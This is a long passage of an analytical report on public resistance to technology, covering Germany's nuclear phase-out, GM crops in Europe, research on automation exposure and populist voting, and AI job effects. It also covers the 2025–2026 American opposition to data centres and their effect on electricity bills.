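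Angela Merkel's centre-right coalition then extended the reactors' lives into the 2030s. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami struck the Fukushima plant in Japan. About 250,000 Germans protested in the following days and weeks, according to *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2020). Merkel suspended the extensions within days and took eight older reactors offline. Later that month her party lost the state of Baden-Württemberg, which it had governed for 58 years, to a coalition led by the Greens. By the end of May her government had returned to closing all the reactors by 2022. The last three shut in April 2023, after a short delay during the energy crisis.

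Jarvis and his co-authors estimated what the closures cost. They trained a machine-learning model on hourly data about German power plants to predict how much each plant would generate given demand, fuel prices, renewable supply and grid limits. They ran it once with the closures and once with the reactors still open. With the closures, coal plants and imported electricity replaced most of the lost nuclear power. They then put a price on the extra fuel, carbon emissions and deaths from air pollution.

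Their working paper put the cost at $12 billion a year, with more than 70% coming from the deaths. According to the environmental magazine Grist, it estimated 1,100 extra deaths a year. These figures imply a value of nearly $8 million per death, and the total depends heavily on that value. In the published version, Jarvis and his co-authors (2022) lowered their estimate of the cost to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, so the working paper's figure of 1,100 deaths may also be too high. They still concluded that a policymaker would have to considerably overestimate the risk or cost of a nuclear accident to think the closures worthwhile.

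Mark Delucchi, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Grist that the study was too narrow. He said everyone already knew that coal probably does more social harm than nuclear power, and that the more important question was how much nuclear power the world should have once it stops burning fossil fuels. Jarvis replied that the debate had focused on electricity prices and carbon and had barely considered air pollution.

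Delucchi's point limits the estimate's use more than it undermines the estimate. A harder problem is working out what Germany would have done without the anti-nuclear movement. The study compares two scenarios from 2011 onwards, and Deschenes (2022) writes in *Out of phase* that the result holds even after accounting for faster investment in renewables. But the movement had been pushing for wind and solar power for decades before 2011. Without it, Germany might have kept its reactors and built fewer turbines, so the estimate isn't enough to judge the movement as a whole.

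Other estimates vary with the comparison they make. WePlanet's *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2026), from a group that campaigns for nuclear power, claims 24,000 premature deaths, or roughly 1,600 a year since 2011. Jan Emblemsvåg argues that Germany would have spent and emitted less if it had backed nuclear power from 2002. Wietschel, Breitschopf and colleagues at several Fraunhofer institutes dispute this in *Critical response to the scientific article*. Their dispute concerns a much longer alternative history, so it mostly doesn't affect the estimate by Jarvis and his co-authors.

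In a 2015 survey, 81% of Germans supported the nuclear phase-out. Deschenes suggests this is because people can easily picture a nuclear accident but can't trace a particular death from lung disease to a particular coal plant. A successful resistance movement can therefore do a good deal of harm without losing support.

### Genetically modified crops in Europe

In late 1996, ships brought the first American genetically modified (GM) soybeans to Europe. A few months earlier, the British government had admitted that "mad cow disease" had probably passed from cattle to people, after years of saying that beef was safe. Shoppers had little reason to trust another official assurance about food. Environmental groups, organic farmers and small farmers' unions led the opposition. Their concerns included harm to wild plants and the power of Monsanto, the American company that sold the seeds.

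Opponents of GM crops in Britain had two good places to apply pressure, fields and supermarkets. The fields were easy to find, and activists pulled up the crops. In 2000 an English jury acquitted 28 Greenpeace campaigners of criminal damage to a field of GM maize. Supermarkets were more important. A handful of chains sold most of Britain's groceries, and once one of them had removed GM ingredients from its own-brand products in 1998, the others had a reason to follow. Switching cost them little because ordinary soya and maize were available, and because the early GM crops were designed to help farmers and gave shoppers no noticeable benefit in taste or price.

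Governments gave way soon afterwards. In June 1999 five members of the European Union said they would block new approvals, and the EU approved no new GM crop or food between late 1998 and 2004. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization and won in 2006, but very little changed on European farms. In 2015 the EU allowed its members to ban the growing of approved GM crops, and more than half did so. The only GM crop that European farmers still grow commercially is an insect-resistant maize, mostly in Spain.

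Opponents stopped a visible use of the technology, but Europe kept importing millions of tonnes of GM soya for animal feed, where shoppers rarely notice it. The opponents may have been wrong about the danger, at least to health. In 2010 the European Commission reviewed a decade of research it had funded and concluded that GM crops were no riskier in themselves than conventionally bred ones. Some of the harm fell on other countries. Zambia refused GM maize as food aid during a severe shortage in 2002, and the political scientist Robert Paarlberg, in *Starved for Science* (2008), blames European influence for keeping GM crops out of much of Africa.

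### Who gains, who loses and who can say no

In *The Lever of Riches* (1990) and later essays, the economic historian Joel Mokyr argues that resistance arises because a new technology usually benefits many people slightly, as customers, and hurts fewer people badly. The losers therefore have more reason to organise. They can't beat the new method on price, so they turn to guild rules, legislation or violence. Mokyr thinks successful societies tend to become less inventive over time as such interests build up. Competition between states works against this, because if a country blocks a useful machine, its neighbours may grow richer or stronger by using it.

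In *The Technology Trap* (2019), Carl Benedikt Frey argues that resistance to a technology depends on whether it replaces workers or helps them do more, and that the outcome depends on whether the losers hold political power. Workers generally accept technologies that help them do more, as the typewriter did for clerks. In Frey's account, European rulers before the industrial revolution often sided with workers against technologies that replaced them, because the rulers feared riots more than they wanted growth. According to a possibly embellished story, Elizabeth I refused a patent for the knitting frame in case it ruined her subjects who knitted by hand. Nottinghamshire knitters later depended on that machine. By 1811 Britain's rulers saw trade and manufacturing as a source of national strength, and the workers had no vote. Wages then stagnated for decades while output grew. Frey worries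 that replaced workers who can vote could now stop a technology that would eventually make most people better off, but testing whether they vote that way requires studies of modern elections.

Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson look at the rulers instead. In *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (2006), they argue that a ruler may block a technology that would enrich the country, and himself, if it also makes it easier for rivals to remove him. A simplified version of the argument fits in one line. Let $q_b$ be his chance of staying in power if he blocks the technology, $q_a$ his chance if he allows it, and $g$ the proportion by which it would increase what he can take from the economy. He blocks it when

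$$q_b > q_a(1+g).$$

Suppose a new technology would make a ruler 30% richer but cut his chance of staying in power from 90% to 60%. Allowing it is worth 0.6 × 1.3 = 0.78 to him and blocking it is worth 0.9, so he blocks it. A very secure ruler doesn't have this worry, and one who faces constant competition risks losing power if he falls behind. Acemoglu and Robinson therefore expect the most obstruction from rulers who are entrenched but feel threatened. Their examples include the emperors of Russia and Austria, who held back railways and factories in the early nineteenth century because they feared revolution.

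Frey's theory fits the Luddites and the Swing rioters well but fits nuclear power and GM crops badly, because most of the people who stopped those two technologies were not workers who would have been replaced. In these cases, voters who feared harm resisted more successfully than workers who feared unemployment. This may be because they had the vote, or because fears about food or radiation can spread to everyone, whereas mainly croppers feared for croppers' jobs.

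The inequality also applies to Merkel, but in her case public opinion lowered $q_a$. Although she had no reason to think that reactors themselves would strengthen her rivals, defending them after Fukushima might have. That risk can lead a democratic leader to act on the public's fear without sharing it.

### Abandoned technologies are common

Four famous cases may give a misleading idea of how often technologies get stopped. *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay by AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas for the legal forum Verfassungsblog, collects many more. States abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they began or considered. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up on weapons that would have scattered radioactive dust. A Soviet committee cancelled an early version of the internet. In England, nobody pursued mechanised sawmills for centuries because many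 people wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Maas said in a separate comment that his longer list had about 160 candidates, many of which still needed investigation.

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, looked more narrowly at valuable technologies that people had slowed over safety or ethical concerns. Her list includes nuclear energy, GM food and human cloning (where religious objections played a part). It also includes vaccines against strep A, which American regulators banned from human trials from the 1970s to the 2000s. Strep A is a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year, so this example also shows that restraint can lead to deaths. Grace concludes that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than most people assume.

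Maas argues that the true number of cases is probably higher still. A weapon that nobody built leaves only a few memos, so it is less likely to appear in history books than one that was built. When people do come across an abandoned project, they tend to assume that it would never have worked.

Some abandoned technologies, though, would never have succeeded even without resistance. Nuclear-powered aircraft needed heavy shielding to protect the crew, and missiles soon did the same job, so cancelling the aircraft may have taken little restraint. Maas suggests that early electric cars lost to petrol partly because buyers thought petrol cars more masculine, but the poor range of the batteries seems a sufficient explanation. Counting cases like these as restraint makes restraint look easier than it is. Whether a technology counts as abandoned also depends on when it is assessed. In 2010 nuclear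 power in the United States would have looked close to abandoned, yet in 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy electricity from a restarted reactor at Three Mile Island.

A list of successes also can't give a success rate, which would require counting the failed attempts at restraint too, including forgotten petitions against machines that everyone now uses. The larger problem for predicting the effects of a backlash is that in most of Maas's cases a government or a funder dropped its own project, often in private and because of cost or rivalry between departments. The list shows that technologies aren't inevitable, but it shows much less about what an angry public can achieve.

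Maas noted that restraint came more easily when a technology took long, uncertain development with no profitable products along the way, when one institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. In 2022 he judged that these conditions were absent or weaker for AI. The public has since come to dislike AI more, but AI companies now also have many more profitable products to defend.

### What the successful movements had in common

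The movements against nuclear power and GM crops succeeded where others failed. They faced a small number of suppliers, had voters on their side and dealt with governments that were willing to give way. These are the clearer differences between the movements that won and those that lost, but they tended to occur together, and there are too few cases to tell which mattered most. Visible sites and ready substitutes can't explain why some movements won, because the movements that lost had them too. For example, a threshing machine in a barn was easy to find, and a man with a flail could replace it.

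AI meets some of the conditions. A data centre is as visible as a reactor, but a trained model is a file that its owner can copy to another country. People can still do most of the work that companies now give to AI, but a government that fears a rival's AI has no obvious substitute for its own. Only a few companies develop frontier models, but others release models that anyone can download. The biggest difference from GM crops is government support. The American and Chinese governments both see AI as a source of national power, whereas European governments never saw GM crops that way.

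| Condition | Luddites | Swing | US nuclear | German nuclear | GM crops in Europe | AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Visible sites | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for growing | Data centres only |
| Ready substitutes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | For many uses |
| Few suppliers | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | At the frontier |
| State willing to give way | No | Some magistrates | Some states and counties | Yes, from 1998, with a reversal | Yes | Some local governments |
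| Opponents could vote | Few | Very few | Yes | Yes | Yes | In democracies |
| Result | Machines spread | Adoption possibly slowed | Few new reactors | All reactors closed | Almost none grown, many imported | Undecided |

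## Do workers displaced by technology turn to populist parties?

Workers whose jobs are vulnerable to robots have been more likely than others to vote for right-wing populists, and American counties that faced more competition from Chinese factories moved towards Donald Trump. The shifts were mostly small, though they may have decided close elections. Nobody has yet shown the same for AI. Frey's worry that replaced workers would vote to stop a technology also has little support so far, because the politicians these workers moved towards campaigned on immigration and trade and hardly mentioned robots.

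### How to measure exposure to robots

Few surveys record why someone lost a job, and a laid-off worker may not know whether to blame a robot, a recession or a bad manager. Economists therefore usually compare places. They start with the share of each town's workers in each industry, measured before the robots arrived. They multiply each share by the number of robots that industry added nationally per thousand workers, and then add up the results:

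$$E_r = \sum_i s_{ri}\,\Delta R_i$$

Here $s_{ri}$ is industry $i$'s share of employment in town $r$, and $\Delta R_i$ is the national rise in robots per thousand workers in that industry.

In one invented town, 40% of workers make cars, 10% process food and the rest work in services. In another, 5% make cars, 15% process food and 80% work in services. If carmakers across the country added 20 robots per thousand workers, food companies added 2 and service firms added none, the car town's exposure would be 0.40 × 20 + 0.10 × 2 = 8.2, and the other town's would be 0.05 × 20 + 0.15 × 2 = 1.3. If the populist vote then rose by 5 points in the car town and 2 points in the other, dividing the 3-point difference by the 6.9 gap in exposure would give about 0.43 points per extra robot per thousand workers. A real study does this for hundreds of places and adjusts for differences such as age, education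 and race.

Researchers use national figures rather than counting the robots in each town because a factory might buy robots in response to a local strike, and the strike could itself change votes. National figures reduce this problem but don't remove it, since a whole industry may automate because it is in trouble at home. Researchers therefore often use robot adoption in other countries to predict adoption in their own. If German and Italian carmakers are buying the same machines, the likely reason is that the machines have improved. Foreign adoption serves the same purpose here as clay soil did in the study of the Swing riots.

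This method has weaknesses that more data won't fix. Car-making towns differ from other towns in many ways, and if they turned to populists for some other reason, researchers will wrongly attribute the shift to robots. The method also only compares places with one another, so it can't detect an effect that robots had everywhere. And it doesn't show who changed their vote. It could have been the laid-off welder or his neighbour who runs a shop.

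Robots have done economic damage that might change votes. *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) estimated that one more robot per thousand American workers lowered the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%.

### Robots, Chinese imports and the 2016 election

Frey, Berger and Chen (2018), in *Political machinery*, applied this approach to the 2016 American presidential election. They found significantly higher support for Trump in local labour markets with more exposure to robots, after allowing for offshoring and competition from imports. Their estimates imply that if exposure to robots had not increased in the years just before the election, Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin would have voted for Hillary Clinton, and she would have won.

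David Autor, David Dorn, Gordon Hanson and Kaveh Majlesi reached a similar conclusion about Chinese imports. In *Importing Political Polarization?* (2020), they measured each area's exposure from its mix of industries and the growth of Chinese imports in each, and used China's sales to other rich countries to isolate the part of the increase that came from China's own growth. More exposed counties shifted towards the Republican candidate in presidential elections. In congressional elections, exposed counties with a white majority became more likely to elect a conservative Republican, while those where minorities were the majority became more likely to elect a liberal Democrat. The four economists call their evidence of an ideological realignment "strong though not definitive". In a separate note on the 2016 election, they calculated that Clinton would have won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin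 if Chinese imports had grown half as fast.

The two teams named different causes for the same result in the same three states, and both can be right. Trump won each state by less than one percentage point, and all three by a total of about 78,000 votes, so anything that moved a fraction of a percent of voters there could have decided the election. Even if robots swung it, their effect may have been too small to notice in most years. The counterfactuals also go beyond what the method directly measures, because they use differences between places to estimate what would have happened if the whole country had changed.

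Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig studied individuals instead, using data from 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015, in their 2021 paper *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*. They point out that a person's current job is a poor guide to how much automation has affected them. A man who lost his job on an assembly line and now drives a van would count as a driver, even though the study is meant to capture people like him. So they estimated which jobs each person would probably have held before robots arrived, given their background. They weighted each job by how easily a machine could do it, then multiplied the result by the pace of robot adoption in the person's country.

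For example, if a man's age, education and region gave him a 30% chance of being a machine operator (with an automation score of 0.8) and a 70% chance of being a driver (0.3), his vulnerability would be 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.45 before multiplying by the national pace. A graduate with a 5% chance of being a machine operator and a 95% chance of being a teacher (0.1) would score about 0.14.

People more vulnerable to automation were more likely to support the radical right, even after controlling for hostility to immigrants, traditional cultural views, fear of losing status and exposure to globalisation. In the same study, signs of economic distress and political dissatisfaction were clear among individuals but disappeared in comparisons between regions. Robots create winners and losers within the same town, and their reactions cancel out in an average. Studies that compare regions may therefore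 understate how strongly the losers reacted.

### Losing standing without losing the job

Many of the workers who turned to populist parties still had jobs, so the word "displaced" may be misleading. *The Declining Middle* (Kurer 2020) used surveys that interviewed the same people over many years to follow workers in routine jobs, such as clerks and machine operators. Support for right-wing populists was concentrated among those who kept their routine jobs while the occupation shrank and lost prestige. Kurer argues that these workers feared losing social status and were drawn to parties that promised to restore the old social order. Unemployment often has a different effect, since unemployed people are less likely to vote.

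If status is the problem, welfare payments might not solve it. In *Did State Responses to Automation Matter for Voters?*, Jane Gingrich (2019) compared voters across rich democracies. She found that workers exposed to automation were more likely to vote for right-wing populists, and that more generous welfare spending did little to weaken the link. Countries may spend more where the damage is worse, which would hide some of the benefit. But the result still counts against the idea that a larger safety net would prevent a backlash by itself.

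Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, offers a way to think about this. Julian Jacobs works at Oxford University and Google DeepMind, and DeepMind supported the research, so a company with an interest in the answer helped to produce it. In a simplified version of his model, the guaranteed income $T^*$ that would persuade someone to give up a job is

$$T^* = M + V,$$

where $M$ is the salary and $V$ is the cash value of the purpose, company and status that the job provides, over and above what the person would find outside it. A worker on $60,000 who values these at $5,000 would need $65,000. If she loses her job and the government replaces her whole salary, she is still $5,000 worse off.

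To estimate $V$, the polling organisation More in Common surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India in June and July 2026. It asked workers what guaranteed income would lead them to quit, starting at 60% of their salary and rising in steps to 120%. About three-quarters would quit for their full salary or less. One in five would not quit even for 120%, and this share was higher among those who valued their work mainly for its purpose (23%) than among those who valued it mainly for its pay (14%).

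These answers only partly support the idea that money can't make up for lost work. The median worker would quit for about 80% of salary, which in the model means that $V$ is negative for most people and they would rather have the free time. The questions were hypothetical, and choosing to leave is very different from being replaced by software. Still, few unemployment schemes pay close to 80% of a salary indefinitely, so welfare spending may have failed to calm voters in Gingrich's study partly because there was too little of it.

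### Which workers expect AI to do political harm

Jacobs also used the survey to ask workers whether AI would be good or bad for their country's political system. He sorted 6,224 workers into four groups by what they valued most in their jobs, and 5,688 of them gave enough information to be included in this analysis. The table gives the results in standard deviations, a measure of how much answers typically vary. Positive numbers mean more pessimism. The last two columns show how pessimism changes when a worker scores one standard deviation higher on expecting AI to replace their own job, or on expecting it to harm jobs in their industry.

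| What they value most in work | Share of workers | Pessimism about AI and politics | Change if they expect to be replaced | Change if they expect harm to their industry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pay and benefits | 26% | +0.19 | −0.08 | +0.41 |
| Purpose and learning | 33% | −0.02 | −0.19 | +0.54 |
| Community | 23% | −0.03 | −0.22 | +0.51 |
| Status | 17% | −0.16 | −0.30 | +0.48 |

People who work mainly for the money were the most pessimistic, but in every group, workers who thought AI was likely to replace them were less worried about its effect on politics than those who didn't. Many of them seem to see replacement as a step to something better. Among status-driven workers who expected AI to take their job, 54% thought it would be good for the number of jobs in their industry, compared with 23% of those who worked mainly for pay. Asking people whether AI will replace them, as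 many polls do, is therefore a poor way to find those with a grievance.

Workers who expected AI to harm their whole industry were much more pessimistic, especially if they valued something other than pay. Some of this link must come from the survey itself, because respondents who are gloomy about AI in one answer tend to be gloomy in the next. In Britain, where the survey included extra questions, people who expected AI to harm their industry were also more likely to say that the political and economic system is rigged for the rich.

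Among 5,295 workers, neither what people valued in their work nor whether they expected AI to replace them predicted support for right-wing or populist parties. In two of the groups, workers who expected more harm to their industry were slightly less likely to support these parties. Each standard deviation increase in expected harm was associated with about 18% lower odds of support among purpose-driven workers and 13% lower odds among status-driven ones.

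This is the best direct evidence so far on AI and populist voting, and it suggests that AI may not simply repeat the effect robots had. But the survey groups right-wing and populist parties together, and in 2026 right-wing parties were governing both the United States and India, so voters who blamed the government for AI's effects would turn against them. The survey also measured people's expectations at a single point in time, whereas the robot studies measured machines that factories had already installed, and people may vote differently once they have actually lost something.

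### What politicians say about AI and work

Voters can only choose among existing parties, and few of these offer to protect workers from AI. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, collected 1,514,950 speeches given in 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. A search for terms related to AI and automation in many languages found 19,411 speeches, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro model classified 5,317 of those as concerning work. Without seeing the speaker's party, the model also recorded whether the speaker described AI as a threat or an opportunity and what the speaker wanted to do about it. On a sample of 538 speeches, it agreed with a human coder 97.8% of the time about which ones concerned AI and work. A second coder checked 190 speeches chosen for their difficulty, and agreement fell to 85.8%.

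Speeches about AI and work rose from roughly 0.2% of all speeches in 2023 to nearly 0.6% in early 2026. Party families differed much more in what they said about the subject than in how often they raised it. Among speeches that took a clear view, about nine in ten from the radical left described AI as a threat to work. In each of the liberal, conservative, Christian democratic and radical-right families, at least 80% of such speeches described it as an opportunity and around a third as a threat (a speech could do both). Social democrats mentioned threats and opportunities about equally often.

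When politicians proposed a response, 55.2% of the proposals were for investing in AI or helping firms adopt it, 21.8% for regulation or restriction, and 20.6% for training. Only 2.3% were for compensating workers who lose out, even though Chueri and Törnberg counted everything from unemployment insurance to shorter working hours as compensation. The largest group of proposals for regulation, at 36.1%, concerned copyright and the creative industries rather than job losses.

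The radical right's enthusiasm for AI is the most important of these results for predicting a backlash. These parties are not trying to win votes from people who fear AI. Chueri and Törnberg suggest that national competition and the danger of falling behind fit their existing message better than workplace regulation does. But a party can gain from the distress a technology causes without opposing the technology. Radical-right parties won votes from workers vulnerable to robots while talking mainly about immigrants. AI could win them votes in the same way, which might lead to a populist government that is hostile to foreigners and friendly to AI companies.

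Speeches are also not laws, and in many parliaments party leaders decide who speaks. A party could change its position quickly if its voters started losing jobs. Chueri and Törnberg say that visible displacement might create an opening for the radical right.

### Has AI cost people their jobs?

The clearest sign of damage so far is among young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University, used payroll records from ADP, which processes wages for millions of Americans. It found a 13% relative decline in employment among 22-to-25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI. In an August 2026 update, employment in this group was 19% below that of their peers. The losses were mostly in jobs where AI tends to do the task itself, such as programming and customer service. The gap remained when the researchers compared workers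 within the same firms, so a few bad years at technology companies don't fully explain it.

The gap would be about 19% if employment fell by 5% in the exposed jobs and grew by 17% in the others, so it doesn't mean that 19% of these workers have lost their jobs. Much of the gap probably consists of people whom firms never hired.

There is no sign of a general rise in unemployment caused by AI, and the title of the August 2026 update begins *No Widespread Displacement*. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records and found that chatbots had essentially no effect on earnings or hours. Its data stopped in 2024, however, before AI agents were in wide use. The Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, found in 2025 that the American mix of occupations had not changed unusually fast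 since ChatGPT appeared.

Even graduates' trouble finding work may have older causes. Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, points out in Free Systems' *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* (2026) that unemployment among recent American graduates rose above the rate for all workers in late 2018, four years before ChatGPT was released. One possible reason is a surge in the number of graduates after 2010. The surge is a better explanation for why graduates in general are struggling than for why young programmers are doing worse than young people in jobs less exposed to AI.

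Forecasts of AI's effect on employment vary far more than the data. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within five years. Economists surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expected unemployment of around 5%, and 6% in 2030 even if AI advanced rapidly.

### Is the real backlash still to come?

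Hall argued in May 2026 that Americans were anxious about AI but that a populist backlash had not begun, because not enough people had yet lost their jobs to AI. He counts anger as a backlash only if voters demand specific punitive policies. In an open-ended Fox News poll in April 2026, at most 1% of respondents named AI as the country's most important issue. Hall also compiled AI bills introduced in state legislatures over three years and found that those about work were modest. Democrats mostly wanted limits on monitoring workers and on automated hiring and firing, while Republicans wanted more data and better workforce planning.

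He predicts that the backlash will arrive if unemployment rises by at least two percentage points and the public clearly blames AI. He calls the number "obviously arbitrary", but it has some basis in recent American elections, where the president's party has lost about one point of the vote for each extra point of unemployment. At that rate, a two-point rise before the 2028 election could reduce the Republican vote by about two points. Trump would have lost in 2024 with a share that much lower.

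That reasoning explains when unemployment changes who wins an election, but not when it produces populism. Voters who punish a president for a recession often elect the other main party. Funke, Schularick and Trebesch (2016), in *Going to Extremes*, studied more than 800 elections in 20 rich countries and found that far-right parties' vote share rose by about 30% after financial crises, but that ordinary recessions had no comparable effect. They suggest that people blame financial crises on an elite. If so, Hall's condition about blame matters more than his two points of unemployment, and AI would easily meet it, since the heads of AI companies have spent years predicting that their products will replace workers.

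Anton Leicht told ChinaTalk, a podcast on technology policy, that much less unemployment would be enough. He thinks a story about 20,000 people losing their jobs to AI could set off a national argument, whether or not AI was the cause, because politicians have such strong incentives to attack technology executives. Some firms already blame AI for layoffs that have little to do with it. He also expects layoffs among young professionals to attract more sympathy than layoffs among steelworkers in their fifties, because many voters have children who hope for professional careers.

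Research on how people judge the economy partly supports him. Free Systems cites work by Stephen Ansolabehere, Marc Meredith and Erik Snowberg, who argue that voters judge the national economy by the circumstances of people like themselves rather than by national statistics. A mother with a secure job may change her vote because her daughter can't find one. A rise in youth unemployment could affect many voters in this way even if it moved the national rate by less than two points.

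Hall is probably right about a backlash over jobs, since people are worried but have made few organised demands. He is less convincing about a backlash against AI as a whole. Nuclear power and GM crops met organised opposition without causing mass unemployment, and by the time he wrote, Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had already proposed a federal moratorium on new data centres. Hall acknowledges the growing calls for moratoria, but thinks much of the opposition may come from people who simply don't want a large building near them. Even so, a moratorium is a concrete demand to halt a change already under way.

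### Would professionals behave like factory workers?

The robot studies are mostly about men in factory towns, and AI seems more likely to affect people in offices. In Jacobs's survey, 40% of white-collar workers thought AI would probably replace them within ten years, compared with 29% of manual and service workers. Alex Karp, who runs the software company Palantir, has said that AI will weaken the economic power of Democratic voters with humanities degrees and strengthen that of working-class men with vocational training. The economists Alex Imas and Soumitra Shukla are less sure. They argue that a job with few tasks may be easier to automate completely than a job with many, even if AI is better at the individual tasks in the second job.

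If professionals lose their jobs, many would probably move left. The study of Chinese imports found that the same economic shock pushed white-majority counties towards conservatives and minority-majority counties towards liberals, which suggests that people interpret a loss through their existing politics. Graduates are already less inclined to vote for the populist right. In the four countries Jacobs studied, the odds that a graduate supported a right-wing or populist party were about 39% lower than for a similar non-graduate. Among British white-collar workers, those who thought AI was more likely to replace them also held more left-wing views on redistribution and corporate power, but manual and service workers didn't show this pattern.

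A left-wing backlash would be more likely to target AI itself. In the parliamentary speeches, radical-left and green politicians tended to describe AI as a threat to work, and the radical left was the only party family that mainly wanted to regulate or restrict it. A left-wing backlash might also have less effect on who wins elections. A car plant closure can ruin a town in a swing state, but laid-off lawyers and programmers tend to live in big cities that have other jobs and vote Democratic anyway.

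Status might matter even more to professionals than it did to Kurer's clerks and machine operators, since many professionals spent years and a great deal of money qualifying. Jacobs's results support this only weakly, since purpose was the main attraction of work for 38% of professionals and 33% of skilled craft workers. Professionals are better able to defend themselves, however. Doctors and lawyers have licensing bodies that can forbid machines to do their work, and they may prefer to lobby quietly for such rules rather than join an anti-elite movement that would probably count them among the elite.

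The robot studies are least useful for understanding how people who never get a first job will vote. The voters Kurer studied were trying to keep a position they had already reached, but a 23-year-old graduate with no job offers has no position to keep. Young people are also the group whose worry about AI is still rising, but they vote less than older people, so the lack of entry-level jobs may first affect elections through their parents' votes.

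## How did data centres become an election issue?

Electricity bills in parts of the United States rose just as companies began proposing enormous data centres in towns that had never had one. Opposition started at planning meetings, reached state governments during 2026 and became an issue in campaigns across the country that November. Voters chose to restrict data centres almost everywhere the question was on the ballot. It is much less clear that the issue decided the larger races, and the opposition has so far delayed only a small share of planned construction.

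### From planning meetings to statewide pauses

In August 2025, St. Charles, Missouri, became one of the first American cities to halt data-centre construction, imposing a one-year ban. Three months later, data centres were an issue in a statewide election in Georgia, where voters choose the commission that decides what the main utility, Georgia Power, may charge. Two Democrats beat Republican incumbents with more than 60% of the vote. Both had campaigned on electricity bills, and Georgia Power was planning new power plants largely to serve data centres. But data centres were only part of the complaint, because much of the increase in bills that customers had already seen came from other costs, including two nuclear reactors that had run far over budget.

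Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national moratorium that December. In March 2026 he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a bill to stop the construction of AI data centres above 20 megawatts (enough to supply roughly 16,000 homes) until Congress passed comprehensive AI legislation. By then, lawmakers in at least 11 states had introduced moratorium bills, according to KBIA's *Temporarily banning data centers draws interest from some state, local officials* (2026). The federal bill has not left committee.

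In April 2026, voters in Festus, Missouri, removed council members after the council had backed a large data centre. That month, Maine's legislature passed what would have been the first statewide moratorium on data centres, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. Most of the opposition was lawful, although someone fired shots at the home of an Indianapolis councillor.

New York instead became the first state to act on 14 July, when Governor Kathy Hochul paused state environmental permits for data centres of 50 MW or more for up to a year while officials write new standards. National Law Review's *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026) notes that the order exempts applications already complete and data centres used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care. The pause also matters less than it may seem, because New York has few data centres. *New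 York's Temporary Data Center Moratorium Could Mean Permanent Losses* (Getlen, 2026) reports that the state has 205 MW in operation and about 9,800 MW planned, a tenth of what developers plan in Texas.

Texas was therefore the bigger surprise. In November 2025 its Republican governor, Greg Abbott, had called the state the "epicenter of AI development". In August 2026 the state stopped approving large new connections to its grid until it had audited the projects already waiting, and in September its environmental regulator stopped issuing permits for data centres. Abbott said he had halted approvals for about 1,800 of them, according to Hindustan Times' *Politicians Who Once Championed Data Centers Are Now Bashing Them*. His Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, had been attacking him over data centres and was catching up in the polls.

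### Do data centres raise electricity bills?

Data centres do raise electricity bills in Ohio and nearby states. A company called PJM runs the grid there, which spans 13 states and the District of Columbia. Electricity suppliers on this grid pay for capacity as well as power. Capacity is a commitment by a power plant's owner to have the plant available when demand is highest. PJM forecasts that peak and holds an auction, accepting the cheapest offers first until it has enough capacity. It then pays every plant it accepts roughly the price of the most expensive one.

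So a small rise in demand can be very expensive. Suppose a grid needs 100,000 MW and pays $50 per megawatt per day, or $5 million a day in total. If data centres add 5,000 MW and the last few plants needed bid $200, every plant gets $200 and the total rises to $21 million a day, more than four times the original cost for 5% more demand.

Something like this happened in PJM's auction for the year beginning June 2025. The price in most of the region rose from about $29 to $270 per megawatt per day, and the total cost reached $14.69 billion. Monitoring Analytics, the market's independent monitor, recalculated the auction with no data centres in the forecast and got about $5.36 billion. Data centres had therefore raised the cost by

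$$\frac{14.69 - 5.36}{5.36} \approx 1.74,$$

or 174%. Some accounts describe this as a rise over one year, but it compares two versions of the same auction. The rise from the previous year was much larger, and it had other causes too. Old plants were closing, new ones were waiting years for a grid connection, and PJM had become stricter about how much capacity each plant could claim.

A household that uses 3 kilowatts at the peak would pay about $24 a month for capacity at the new price. The monitor estimates that data centres account for 64% of the total cost, which is about $15 of the household's $24. These figures assume that the supplier passes on the whole charge, as suppliers generally do in Ohio and New Jersey. Some of the data centres in the forecast may never open, in which case households are paying to prepare for demand that won't exist.

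The evidence that data centres raise electricity prices is weaker elsewhere. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle reported in 2025 that prices had tended to rise less over the previous five years in states where electricity demand grew, because utilities can spread the fixed cost of their wires over more sales. That may change once utilities have to build new plants. Virginia's legislative auditors expect data centres to raise costs for other customers in the state. Critics also blame data centres for increases that have several causes. The New Republic says that energy prices rose 41.6% over five years in Pennsylvania and Ohio, which it describes as "studded with data centers", but residential electricity prices rose by roughly 30% nationwide over about the same period.

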